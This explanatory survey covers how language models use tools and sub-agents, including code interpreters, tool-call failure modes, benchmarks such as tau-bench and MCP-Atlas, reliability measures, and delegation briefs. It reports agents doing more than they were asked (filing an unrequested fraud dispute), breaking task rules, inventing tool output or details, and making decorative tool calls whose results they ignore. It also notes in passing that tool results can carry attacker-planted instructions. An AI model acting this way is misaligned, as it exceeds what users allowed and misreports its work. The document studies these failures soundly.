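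The measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Pass@k at a high k therefore shows roughly which answers are in the model's empirical support, including those it rarely gives. The table shows the results in percent.

| Test | Attempts (k) | With Python, trained | Text only, original model |
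|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 78.3 | 63.3 |
| | 256 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4 | 51.8 |
| | 256 | 96.7 | 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 1 | 51.3 | 35.9 |
| | 256 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

On the two AIME tests, the gap narrows with more attempts, to two or three problems at 256. It hardly narrows on the larger set, where the model with Python solved 15.4% of the problems that the model without it never solved in 256 attempts, and failed on only 1.8% that the other did solve.

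The two models differ in training as well as in the tool, so the comparison does not isolate the interpreter's effect. Lin and Xu trained a text-only version but left it out of the test with 256 attempts. They rely instead on an earlier finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning usually improves a text model's first attempt, but that the trained model falls behind the original when both get many attempts. If this also holds for Qwen3-8B, training alone cannot explain the gap at 256 attempts. The limit of 16,384 tokens probably matters too, because a higher limit would help the text model more. This fits the theory, in which the advantage of code depends on the token budget.

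In Lin and Xu's tests, Python also helped with problems that were not plain computation. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1, for an abstract problem that computation cannot solve, to 5, for a direct application of a textbook algorithm. The model with Python had its largest lead over the model without it on problems rated 4 and 5, but it was still about nine points ahead at 256 attempts on problems rated 2.5 or lower.

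One of their examples shows how code can help beyond arithmetic. The problem concerns polygons with m sides of length a and n sides of length b, inscribed in a circle of radius a + b, and asks for how many pairs (m, n) up to 100 such a polygon exists. The model first reasoned in text and reduced the geometry to one equation:

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

The model then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs for a solution and found 940 that had one. Finding the equation took insight, but the program replaced the argument a person would need to finish the problem. A low rating means the known solution is abstract, but a numerical search may still find the answer. The nine points therefore show that code helps with problems that people solve by insight, but not that it gives the model more insight.

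### Calculator or algorithm

*Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using code. In the calculator pattern, the model reasons in text and uses code for single calculations or checks. In the algorithmic pattern, it writes the whole problem as a program. The polygon solution is mostly algorithmic. A model uses the calculator pattern when it works out Birch's growth itself and then has Python divide 12 by 50.

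The wrong choice can make a sound plan fail. One of their examples asks for the first ten-digit prime number in the decimal digits of π. In one attempt, the model tested each successive block of ten digits in a separate call until it ran out of context. More context would not have helped, because the prime, 5926535897, starts at the fourth decimal and so spans the first two blocks. A single program that scanned the digits found it.

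To teach a small model to choose between the patterns, Xu and colleagues had a larger model solve problems using both. The small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, first learned to copy both kinds of solution, then trained on pairs in which the larger model had marked the more suitable one. On AIME 2024, this second stage raised the share of answers that used code and were correct from 6.6% to 26.7%, or from two problems to eight. But the share of answers that used any code also rose, from 26.7% to 50.0%. On MATH-500, the model used code more often after the second stage, but the share of its answers with code that were correct stayed at about nine in ten. The results also leave out correct answers without code, so they do not show whether the model solved more problems overall. The distinction between the patterns is useful, but the evidence that this training improves the choice is weak.

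Lin and Xu instead tried to get their model to experiment with code earlier, because it tended to reason at length in text and call Python only at the end. They first added a small bonus to the score of correct runs that used code early, but this made training collapse because of how reinforcement learning compares runs within a group.

Suppose four runs are all correct and first use code after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Each scores 1, plus or minus a small adjustment for timing. Computing the advantages subtracts the group's mean, which cancels the 1, and divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies the small differences that remain. However small the adjustment, the advantages come to about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training makes the two runs that used code later less probable, even though they are correct.

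Their solution, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization, first calculates the advantage from correctness alone, A_c, and then adds a limited correction:

A = A_c + clip( δ · (p − mean p) / mean L, −k · A_c, k · A_c )

Here p is the position of the first code in the run, L is the length of the run, and the means cover the correct runs that contain code. The number δ is negative, so early code raises the advantage, and "clip" keeps the correction between the two limits. For example, if two correct runs with A_c = 1 and an average length of 8,000 tokens first use code after 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, then with δ = −2 and k = 0.7 their advantages become 1.25 and 0.75, respectively. If all runs in the group are correct, both A_c and the correction are zero.

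The method made the model use code earlier and more often, as intended. On AIME 2025, the first call came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy did not measurably change, but using code this way may make a model's work easier to follow.

### Search, proof checkers and outside memory

The guessing argument is weak for a calculator but strong for search. Suppose a model considers 1,000 values equally likely for each of the six revenue figures for Alder, Birch and Cedar. Its chance of guessing all six is one in 10¹⁸, and reasoning cannot improve it. Lin and Xu add that the argument holds even if search rankings change, as long as some results contain information that the model could not have guessed.

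But a larger support contains more wrong answers as well as more right ones. If a website misprints Birch's revenue, a model that finds the figure there will probably give the wrong growth rate. *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (2026) reports how models handle such errors in questions about music, such as whether a piece changes key. When the tool's output stated the correct conclusion, all the models were nearly perfect. When the researchers reversed the conclusion, accuracy fell to 0% for every model, including the most advanced, even when the recording was available to check. The effect may be smaller on the web, where a model can look for a second source.

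The same experiments show that models can answer wrongly even when a tool returns a correct result. When the models had no recording and needed one step of reasoning to get from the tool's output to the answer, the open models' accuracy fell from 100% to about 35%, where guessing would give 25%. The accuracy of Google's Gemini models fell less.

Even a yes or no from a proof checker or a set of software tests lets a model abandon a wrong attempt early. It also makes repeated attempts more useful, because the checker can pick out a correct answer. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 256 answers is correct, but a user without a checker does not know which one to trust. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that lets a program check every step. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model from November 2026, did this for the proof of Fermat's Last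 Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Software tests give a weaker guarantee, because a program can pass them all and still fail on a case they don't cover.

External memory lets a model carry out algorithms that have to store more values than its context window can hold. The model keeps the values in a file and reads a few at a time. It still has to choose the right values to read, and a mistake it saves early on will affect every later step that uses it.

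### Right answers from weaker arguments

A model that can test thousands of cases may stop trying to work out why a pattern holds. The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so a program that tests those 40 cases finds no exception. At n = 40 the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A complete search is enough when a question only needs a number as its answer, but testing a finite number of cases can't replace a proof about all numbers.

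Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, looked for this problem in seven models. They collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient, and tested the models on 1,000 of them with and without a code interpreter. For problems with correct final answers, GPT-5 compared the two solutions and chose the one with fewer errors in its argument. In the last column of the table, a figure below 50% means GPT-5 chose the solution without the tool more often.

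| Model | Correct without tool (%) | Correct with tool (%) | Argument with tool preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 |

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared seven models with and without a tool. Six gave more correct answers with the tool, but for five of the seven, GPT-5 preferred the arguments made without it. This preference generally grew with the number of tool calls. With the tool, the models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more logical errors and more unjustified assumptions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 solutions that looked especially suspect and found that in 54.3% of them, the model had used computation in place of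 the necessary reasoning, which they call tool-induced myopia.

The effect is modest, and it is less clear for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which gained the most accuracy from the tool and whose arguments GPT-5 preferred when they used it. Another measure, the share of a reference solution's steps missing from the model's answer, rose only from 46.2% to 48.8% on average. It also penalises valid proofs that take a different route. All the models, including the judge, date from 2025 or earlier.

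Instruction and training also seem to affect the habit. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to treat the results of code only as hints, the judge preferred its arguments in 52.7% of comparisons with the ordinary tool-using version, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training on pairs of better and worse arguments raised the preference to 58.2% and accuracy slightly, to 27.6%.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and call a tool without using the result. *CodeV* (2025), a study of models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image, found such "decorative" calls in a model named Thyme. The researchers trained their own model, CodeV, with rewards for useful tool calls as well as correct answers. Its answers relied on the tool's output 1.3 to 2 times as often as those of other tool-using models. A score based only on the final answer, like the one Cheng and colleagues used,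 cannot detect a decorative call.

### Newer models with and without tools

Tools still improved the scores of much stronger models in 2026, but tests with and without tools often differ in other ways too. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's results from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview answered 56.8% correctly without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. The harness blocked websites known to discuss the questions, to keep the model from looking up the answers. But the version with tools could also work through as many as three million tokens, which may account for some of the 7.9-point gain.

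Differences between testers can be almost as large. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* cites Anthropic's score of 59.0% on the same exam without tools. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports an independent result of 53% for the same model, which refused to answer 9% of the questions. Comparing one tester's score with tools to another's score without them is therefore unreliable.

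The largest gap is on GDP.pdf, a test of 100 practical tasks with PDF documents. Fable 5 completed 29.8% without tools. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model reached 72.7% in an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. Most of the improvement came with the change of harness, and Python added about 15 points.

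## How tool calls fail

A model has to decide whether it needs a tool, choose one, fill in the inputs, read the result and decide what to do next, and it can go wrong at any of these steps. The harness's check against the schema catches malformed calls, but it usually doesn't catch well-formed calls that the model shouldn't have made.

### Failures in the order of the loop

When a user asks for Birch's revenue, a model with the get_revenue tool may skip the call and give a figure from memory. It may also make the opposite mistake and look up Birch's revenue when the user only wants to know what "revenue" means. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models for both mistakes on 1,000 questions from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. On the 750 questions that needed a tool, the tool returned a made-up value that differed from the one a model would probably remember, so answers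 from memory were easy to recognise.

Grok-4.3 did best, calling the tool and using the result properly on 86.3% of these questions, though its lead over the next two models may be due to chance. Skipping the call was the most common failure for every model but one, with rates between 11.8% and 28.5%. On the 250 questions that needed no tool, 17 of the models made a call on at most 1.6%. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-70B, which made one on 77.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B, on 98.4%. Qwen2.5-72B is about as large as the bigger Llama model and never made a needless call, so the Llama models' needless calls probably come from training rather than size. A harness can detect that no call took place, but not whether the question needed one. If a developer knows that every request needs a lookup, the harness can require a call.

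A model can also choose the wrong tool. In a case from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark by the data company Scale AI, a user wanted the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising and the date and location of the user's own most successful advertising campaign. GLM 4.5 found the abstract, but then searched a database that held only information about a construction company and told the user that it could find no campaign data. GPT-5 had the same tools and found the campaigns in the workspace program Notion. GLM 4.5's calls were valid, so a harness had no error to report.

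Some models call tools even when none of them fits the problem. In *ToolMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned the steps of worked mathematics solutions into about 12,000 small Python tools. They then removed the tools each problem needed and left five others from the same branch of mathematics. Llama 3-8B still called a tool on 92.9% of problems and solved 8.1%, compared with 14.6% when it also had the right tools. Claude-4.6 called tools on 65.6% of problems when it had only the right ones and on 15.2% when it had only the wrong ones, and it solved about 98% in both cases.

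The easiest failure to catch is a call to a tool that doesn't exist, such as get_acquisitions when the list contains only get_revenue. ToolScan, a 2024 study summarised in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), includes invented tool names among seven recurring errors. The harness can detect four by checking the call against the list of tools and their schemas: invented tool names, wrong input names, wrong input types and invalid formatting. It can detect a fifth, repeated calls, by comparing each call with earlier ones. Detecting the other two, wrong input values and too few calls, requires knowing what the user wanted.

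Wrong values often arise because the user left something out. If the user asks for Birch's revenue without naming a year, the model may fill in 2024. The schema requires a whole number, so the call goes through. In a 2024 test with incomplete instructions, models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard*.

Even after a correct call, the model may not use the result. Soni's test counts cases where the tool returns one figure and the model answers with another. Most models did this on fewer than 6% of the questions that needed a tool, but Llama-3.1-8B did it on 30.4%. Some models also added details the tool had not returned, at rates of up to 2.4%. A program can check whether the answer contains the returned value, but it will reject some correct answers that word the value differently. Soni's program alone scored Grok-4.3 at 80.7%, about six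 points lower than the majority vote of the program and two language models. A result can also contain instructions that an attacker planted, which is also a security problem.

When a call fails, repeating it unchanged rarely helps. *𝜏³-Bench*, a set of tests from Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, includes phone calls with background noise. An agent that mishears one letter of a confirmation code cannot verify the caller, and some agents never recover from such failures. Submitting the same code again is useless, but asking the caller to repeat it may work. A harness can stop an agent after a set number of identical calls, but it should allow some repeats, because a call that failed due to a network fault may succeed the second time.

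The last failure is stopping early, as GLM 4.5 did after one unsuccessful search. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* describes weak agents that search a bank's documents only once, at the start of a conversation. Stronger agents search again when the customer mentions something new, such as a medical emergency. Other agents do too much, such as also filing a fraud dispute when the customer asked only for a replacement card. A harness can catch an unfinished task only if it has a test for completion, such as a list of files that must exist.

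Scale AI sorted the failed tasks on MCP-Atlas by cause. Averaged over all the models, 36.0% of failures involved no tool call at all, 25.8% were incomplete work, 14.2% were wrong or missing inputs, and 8.5% were wrong conclusions from correct steps. In the two largest groups, the harness has nothing invalid to reject. The averages include many weak models, so the best current models may fail in different proportions.

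### Three ways to score tool use

The easiest way to test tool use is to compare the model's call with a correct one. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, split each call into the function's name and its inputs and check these against accepted answers, so differences in spacing or order do not matter. The method needs no working tool and can cover thousands of functions. But it may reject an unusual call that would have worked, and a correct call is only one step towards a correct answer. The leaderboard has therefore come to test more than individual calls. In its fourth version, from July 2025, tasks such as web search and the use of memory make up 40% of the score and conversations over several turns 30%, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL*. Recognising that no function fits counts for 10%.

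A second method is to check what the calls changed instead of the calls themselves. In Sierra's τ-bench, first released in 2024, an agent serves a simulated customer and works on a simulated company database. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct one. If the customer wanted a card frozen, the database must show it as frozen, whatever the agent told the customer. The main weakness of this method is that the answer key can be wrong. The March 2026 version, τ³-bench, corrected older tasks that had wrong or ambiguous expected actions. Amazon and other outsiders had found many of them.

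That version also added a bank with 698 internal documents, about 195,000 tokens. The average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls, and some of the necessary tools appear only in the documents. One task combines a disputed payment with a request for a higher credit limit. The agent has to find both policies, notice that the order of the two requests matters, and refuse a later demand that breaks the rules. At release, GPT-5.2 had the best score, 25.5%. Even when Sierra gave the models the right documents, the best score was about 40%, so most of the difficulty lay in understanding and applying the rules.

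Toolathlon also checks results with a program, but its 108 tasks span many ordinary applications and take about 20 turns each. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, 2026) introduced the benchmark and reported a top score of 38.6%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

When the answer to a question is text, testers can check its facts instead. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks for 36 real MCP servers. Each task comes with 10 to 25 tools, including five to ten that are plausible but unnecessary, and usually takes three to six calls. A language model compares the answer with a list of facts and scores each fact 1, 0.5 or 0. An answer passes if its average score is at least 0.75. In the advertising task, GLM 4.5 got two of five facts right, so it failed with a score of 0.4. On a sample of 100 tasks, the judging model agreed with the majority of three human judges 78%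 of the time.

The table gives the highest scores in percent. All except Toolathlon's are from 2026. The figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, come from its *𝜏²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* and *AutomationBench-AA*.

| Benchmark | What the score measures | Highest scores | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard, version 4 | Correct calls and longer tasks | 77.5, the best of 56 model variants | LLM Reference |
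| MCP-Atlas | Facts in the answer | Muse Spark 1.1: 88.1; Claude Fable 5.1: 87.2; Claude Opus 5: 85.8 | Scale AI |
| τ²-bench, telecom | Final state | JT-35B-Flash: 99.1; GLM-5.2: 99.1 | Artificial Analysis |
| τ³-bench, banking | Final state | Qwen3.8 Max: 51.3; Grok 4.6: 50.7; Muse Spark 1.3: 50.5 | Artificial Analysis |
| AutomationBench-AA | Objectives met without breaking a rule | Gemini 4 Neon: 79.3; Gemini 4 Carbon: 77.8 | Artificial Analysis |
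| Toolathlon | Final state | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 38.6 | Li |

The telecom test can no longer separate the best models, and the top two on MCP-Atlas are within each other's margin of error. A change in the rules can affect scores more than a change of model. In April 2026 Scale AI adopted a better judge, retried calls that had failed for temporary reasons, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 calls. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 62.3% to 69.8% under the new rules.

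AutomationBench-AA replaced the banking test in Artificial Analysis' overall index in September 2026. Its 657 unpublished tasks, from the software company Zapier, involve business applications for sales, finance and other departments. A model gets partial credit for each objective it meets, but breaking any rule reduces the task's score to zero. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% in September, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of tasks. The later Gemini 4 Neon met 94% of objectives but scored 79.3%, and broken rules account for the whole difference. Full completion is a more useful measure than the main score for users who need the entire job done.

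### Succeeding every time

A company that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to succeed on every attempt, and an average does not show whether it does. The original τ-bench therefore introduced pass^k, which systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* defines as the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of the same task. Pass@k, the measure in Lin and Xu's experiments, requires only one success in k attempts, so it rises with k while pass^k falls. For N tasks with success probabilities p₁ to p_N,

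pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Nᵏ) / N

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts at a task (pass^8) is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A second agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half also averages 80%, but its average pass^8 is (1 + 0.6⁸) / 2, or about 51%. The second agent is more useful because its owner can find out which tasks it does reliably and use it only for those.

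Real agents do much better on some tasks than on others. On Sierra's banking tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 25.5% of the time on one attempt and 9.3% of the time on all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded on all four only 0.4% of the time. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. After one success, the chance that three more attempts at the same task would also succeed rose from about 36% (9.3/25.5) to 55% (20.6/37.4), so the newer model was more consistent as well as more often right. Sierra had also standardised the search tools in the meantime, which may explain part of the gain.

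Model rankings can depend on the measure. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, GPT-5.2 scored 68% on a single attempt and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%. When models had to succeed on all three attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 led 58% to 53%.

### Errors over a long task

If each step in a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one error ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and less than 8% of the time if each step is 95% reliable.

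This calculation assumes that no error is ever repaired, which is wrong for most agents. A program that crashes returns an error message, and the agent can correct the program and run it again. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the probability of success becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99 and the agent recovers from an error with probability r = 0.9, only one step in a thousand leaves an error behind, and 50 steps succeed about 95% of the time. The agent still makes as many mistakes as it would without recovery. Success on a long task therefore depends as much on noticing errors as on avoiding them, and a tool that reports its failures clearly can help more than a slightly more accurate model.

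An agent can rewrite a program that fails, but it cannot take back a sent email or repair an error it never notices, such as a wrong year in a valid call. Some steps also matter far more than others. In Sierra's voice tests, an agent that mishears a customer's name or email address cannot get into the account, so it fails at everything that follows. Calculations that treat all steps as equal and independent miss this difference. A task of 50 steps that each succeed 99% of the time has about a 61% chance of success, and so does a task with one 61% step and 49 certain ones, but in the second task the developer has only one step to fix.

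Choi and colleagues found that accuracy fell as problems required more dependent tool calls, even when the right tools were available. This is consistent with the success rates of individual calls multiplying across a chain, but does not confirm it, since problems with more steps may also be harder in other ways.

### More tools and more reasoning

Anthropic's tests of tool search suggested that long lists of tools lower accuracy. Choi and colleagues tested this more systematically by adding 5, 10, 20 or 50 unnecessary tools at five levels of similarity to the right ones. Very similar tools lowered accuracy the most on problems with many steps. With five moderately similar tools, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell only from 57.9% to 55.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose by one point.

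The effect of similarity varied by model. Choi and colleagues measured how well accuracy holds up when unnecessary tools are available. As the tools became more similar, this score fell from 94.3% to 86.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, stayed near 90% for GPT-4o-mini, and rose from 66.1% to 73.0% for Llama 3-8B. Five extra tools had little effect on the strongest models in the study, but this is weak evidence that those models choose tools well. GPT-5 solved 99.2% of the problems while calling a tool on at most about 5% of them, so it seldom had to choose. Questions about a company database would be a better test, because a model cannot work out the database's contents by reasoning.

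It is unclear whether stronger training in reasoning leads to more or fewer invented calls. Soni's results allow one fairly close comparison, between QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained for reasoning, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size and family. The reasoning model added invented details to a tool's result in 1.9% of cases, against 0.8% for the chat model, and skipped necessary calls more often (16.0% against 12.1%). But inventing a detail in an answer is a different error from calling a tool that does not exist, and the difference in invented details amounts to about eight answers out of 750. Another reasoning model, Grok-4-1-Fast-Reasoning, invented details in only 0.1% of cases. Soni also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which may have put models that reason at length at a disadvantage.

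The choice of training examples also seems to matter. When Cheng and colleagues trained their smaller model to copy only runs with tool calls, it made up program output. Adding examples of reasoning in text alone did not fully solve the problem, since 19% of the model's attempts without the tool still ran into the token limit, compared with none before this training. These results come from the copying stage, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

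The benefit of reasoning is clearer for whole tasks. In Sierra's comparison of text and voice agents, text models that reasoned before answering completed about 85% of the customer-service tasks, compared with about 54% for those that did not. Models that reason may still occasionally invent details.

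## How a subtask is handed to a sub-agent

The harness can check both inputs to get_revenue before the tool runs. A call that starts a sub-agent has one important input, the brief, which is ordinary text. The harness can reject a call that has no brief, but it can't check whether the brief describes the right task.

### One handoff from start to finish

For the question about Alder, Birch and Cedar, the main agent first decides whether to delegate. A sub-agent needs a brief, a loop of its own and a report, which is too much effort for a fact that one search would turn up. Delegation makes sense here because the answer depends on a few lines in three long annual reports, and the searches can run at the same time. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly tells its main agent to delegate searches that take many steps and do short ones directly.

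The main agent then makes three calls, one per company. In some systems, it chooses more than the brief. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of main agents, the main agent sets each new sub-agent's role, model, tools and starting text during the task.

A weak brief for Birch might be a single line:

```
Find out how fast Birch's revenue grew last year and why.
```

A sub-agent that answers "24%, on strong demand" has done everything this brief asks. A better one looks like this:

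```
Question: By how much did Birch's revenue grow from 2024 to 2025, and why?
Purpose: The user wants to know which of Alder, Birch and Cedar grew fastest.
  Report anything that would make Birch's growth hard to compare.
Known so far: A news article gives 2025 revenue as $62 million. Not confirmed.
Sources: Birch's own annual reports. Use news articles only to find them.
Limits: Read only. At most 15 tool calls. Other agents cover Alder and Cedar.
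Answer: Both revenue figures in millions of dollars, the growth rate and the
  main causes, with a page reference for each. List what you could not confirm.
Stop: When both figures come from annual reports, or after 15 calls. If a
  report is missing, say so and do not use another year.
```

Most of these lines follow the advice in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which also warns against ever delegating "fix everything". The lines on purpose and on what is already known follow Lan and colleagues, who tell the main agent to write as if to a new collaborator. They report that sub-agents given a bare instruction tend to search aimlessly or recheck facts the main agent has already settled. Stating the purpose also helps the sub-agent report facts that the main agent doesn't know to ask for. This brief doesn't mention a purchase, but a sub-agent that knows about the comparison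 has a reason to report one.

The sub-agent's context window starts with its standing instructions, its tool descriptions and the brief. It contains none of the main agent's reasoning and neither of the other two briefs. From there the sub-agent runs the same loop as any other agent. It finds the two annual reports, notes the revenue figures, and comes across a passage about the smaller rival. After nine calls it has what the brief asked for, so it writes its report and stops:

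```
Birch's revenue rose 24%, from $50 million in 2024 (2024 report, p. 38) to
$62 million in 2025 (2025 report, p. 41). $8 million of the 2025 figure came
from a competitor that Birch bought that year (2025 report, p. 12). Without it,
revenue grew 8%. Not confirmed: the competitor's revenue before the purchase.
```

The harness passes this text to the main agent as the result of the call. *RobotUse* (2026), which applies delegation to robots, writes the step as

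Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ ⊕ (gᵢ, ρ(h⁽ⁱ⁾))

where Hᵢ is the main agent's history, gᵢ the subgoal it handed over, h⁽ⁱ⁾ the sub-agent's history and ρ the step that turns this history into a report. If Birch's two annual reports come to 150,000 tokens, h⁽ⁱ⁾ contains all of them, while the main agent's history grows by only a few hundred. In *RobotUse*, a sub-agent also returns early if it finds that the subgoal itself needs rethinking.

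The harness still needs its own limits, because a sub-agent may search for something that doesn't exist. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, a large share of Lan and colleagues' sub-agents reached the 50-turn limit. When a sub-agent's context window fills up, their harness goes back one step and makes it write a report from what it has.

With all three reports in its context window, the main agent can determine that Birch grew fastest in total and Alder grew fastest without purchases. It can also open the cited pages before it answers, which is why Lan and colleagues require citations. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, 26.4% of their main agent's calls opened a web page and only 11.1% were searches, mostly because it was following links from its sub-agents' reports.

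One recorded run shows why checking helps. The question gave a series of clues to an Australian motorway, and three sub-agents all identified it as the Coomera Connector in Queensland. The main agent noticed that the consortium building the motorway was not the one that had built the railway in one of the clues, although the company Fulton Hogan belonged to both. It sent out two more sub-agents, one with a brief to check whether Fulton Hogan had led both groups. That sub-agent reported that it had, and cited the company's own project page.

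### How a sub-agent differs from a tool

A sub-agent appears in the main agent's list of tools, so a model that can call tools can already start one. Delegation therefore looks like any other tool call, but what happens between the request and the result is very different.

| | Tool, such as get_revenue | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A schema, which the harness can check | A brief in ordinary language |
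| Predictability | Fixed code, usually with the same result for the same input | Steps and results can differ each time |
| Visibility of the steps | A developer can read the code in advance | The main agent sees only the report, though the harness can keep a full record |
| Memory | Whatever the program stores | Its own context window, which some products can reopen later |
| Cost | Usually small and known in advance | Many calls to a model, with no fixed number unless the harness sets a limit |
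| Discretion | None beyond its code | Chooses sources, order and depth, and when the work is done |

Most of the other rows in the table follow from the sub-agent's discretion. Because the sub-agent chooses its steps, nobody can list them beforehand, and their number and cost vary. This discretion is also the reason to delegate. If a developer could write down every step of the search through Birch's reports, an ordinary program would do the job more cheaply.

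Some tools contain a language model. AutoCodeRover, a program that repairs software, uses one model to describe in plain words which searches to run and a second to turn that description into valid requests, according to an analysis of its source code in *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026). OpenAI's Codex has a model that rates how risky a planned action is. AutoCodeRover's second model and Codex's risk-rating model don't choose what happens next, so both count as tools, although their answers are less predictable than a calculator's.

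Unpredictable results don't make a tool an agent. A web search may return different pages tomorrow, and a program that simulates dice can give a different number each time, but neither has a goal or picks its own next step.

A model that calls itself is harder to classify as a tool or a sub-agent. In October 2025, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced recursive language models, a way to handle texts that don't fit into a context window. The harness stores the text as a variable in a Python interpreter and gives the model only the question and some basic facts about the text, such as its length. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a language model on each. To find every purchase mentioned in 300 annual reports, for example, it could run one call per report and collect the answers in a list. In the main experiments,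 the called model had no tools and answered one question about one piece, so it was a tool by the test of counting loops. If each copy gets its own interpreter and decides how to divide its piece further, it is a sub-agent.

Repeated delegation can also go on forever if each agent passes its whole task to the next. *LCM* (2026), a system for managing long contexts, guards against this by requiring a sub-agent that delegates to state both the work it is handing over and the work it is keeping, which it cannot do if it hands over everything.

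Lan and colleagues call their system a single agent that manages its context, because the main agent and the sub-agents are the same model. They use this label to justify comparing the system with single agents that shorten their own histories. By Kim and colleagues' definition, however, it is a multi-agent system.

### Forms of delegation in coding agents

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026. Nine can delegate, one of them only through an add-on, and most use sub-agents that start with a fresh context and report back.

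Mistral Vibe, made by Mistral, has the simplest way of handing off subtasks. Its main agent starts one sub-agent at a time, waits for it to finish, and can use only a type meant for exploring code. Hermes, an open-source agent, runs up to three sub-agents at once and by default doesn't let them start others. In OpenCode, also open source, the main agent receives only the sub-agent's final text but can reopen the same sub-agent later with a follow-up question. Codex can start one sub-agent for each row of a spreadsheet and require them all to answer in the same format, which would suit a question about each of 500 companies.

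A second form is the fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the main agent's context. Claude Code gives the fork an exact copy of the main agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, so the provider can reuse the processing it has already done on that text. This makes the fork cheaper. Codex lets the main agent pass on either the full history or only the most recent turns. Even the full history leaves out earlier tool calls and reasoning, and keeps the instructions, the user's messages and the final answers.

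A fork needs less explanation than a fresh sub-agent, but it inherits the main agent's mistakes. If the main agent has wrongly concluded that Birch made no purchases, a fork starts from that conclusion. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* therefore recommends forks for continuing a line of reasoning elsewhere and fresh sub-agents for an independent judgement.

In a transfer of control, the second agent takes over the conversation, and the first doesn't wait for a report. OpenAI's software kit for building agents supports this as a "handoff". For example, a customer-service agent can pass a refund request to a specialised agent, which then talks to the customer directly. This suits conversations, where one agent at a time has to answer. It would not work for the three companies, because one agent has to compare the results. Among coding agents, an earlier version of OpenHands came closest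 to a transfer of control by letting one sub-agent at a time work in the same record of events as the main agent. By July 2026, its developers had replaced this with separate conversations that return a summary.

Finally, the sub-agent can run on another company's computers, which is the purpose of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) that Google introduced in April 2025. MCP connects an agent to tools, while A2A lets one agent find another, prove its identity and exchange messages with it. Each remote agent publishes a description of its skills. When it receives a task, it can reply that it is still working or needs more information, which a simple tool call doesn't allow. A financial-data company could offer such an agent, and the main agent could send it the brief about Birch without knowing which model or tools it uses. Of the eleven systems, only Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, supported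 A2A directly, and its module for letting other agents control it was still experimental.

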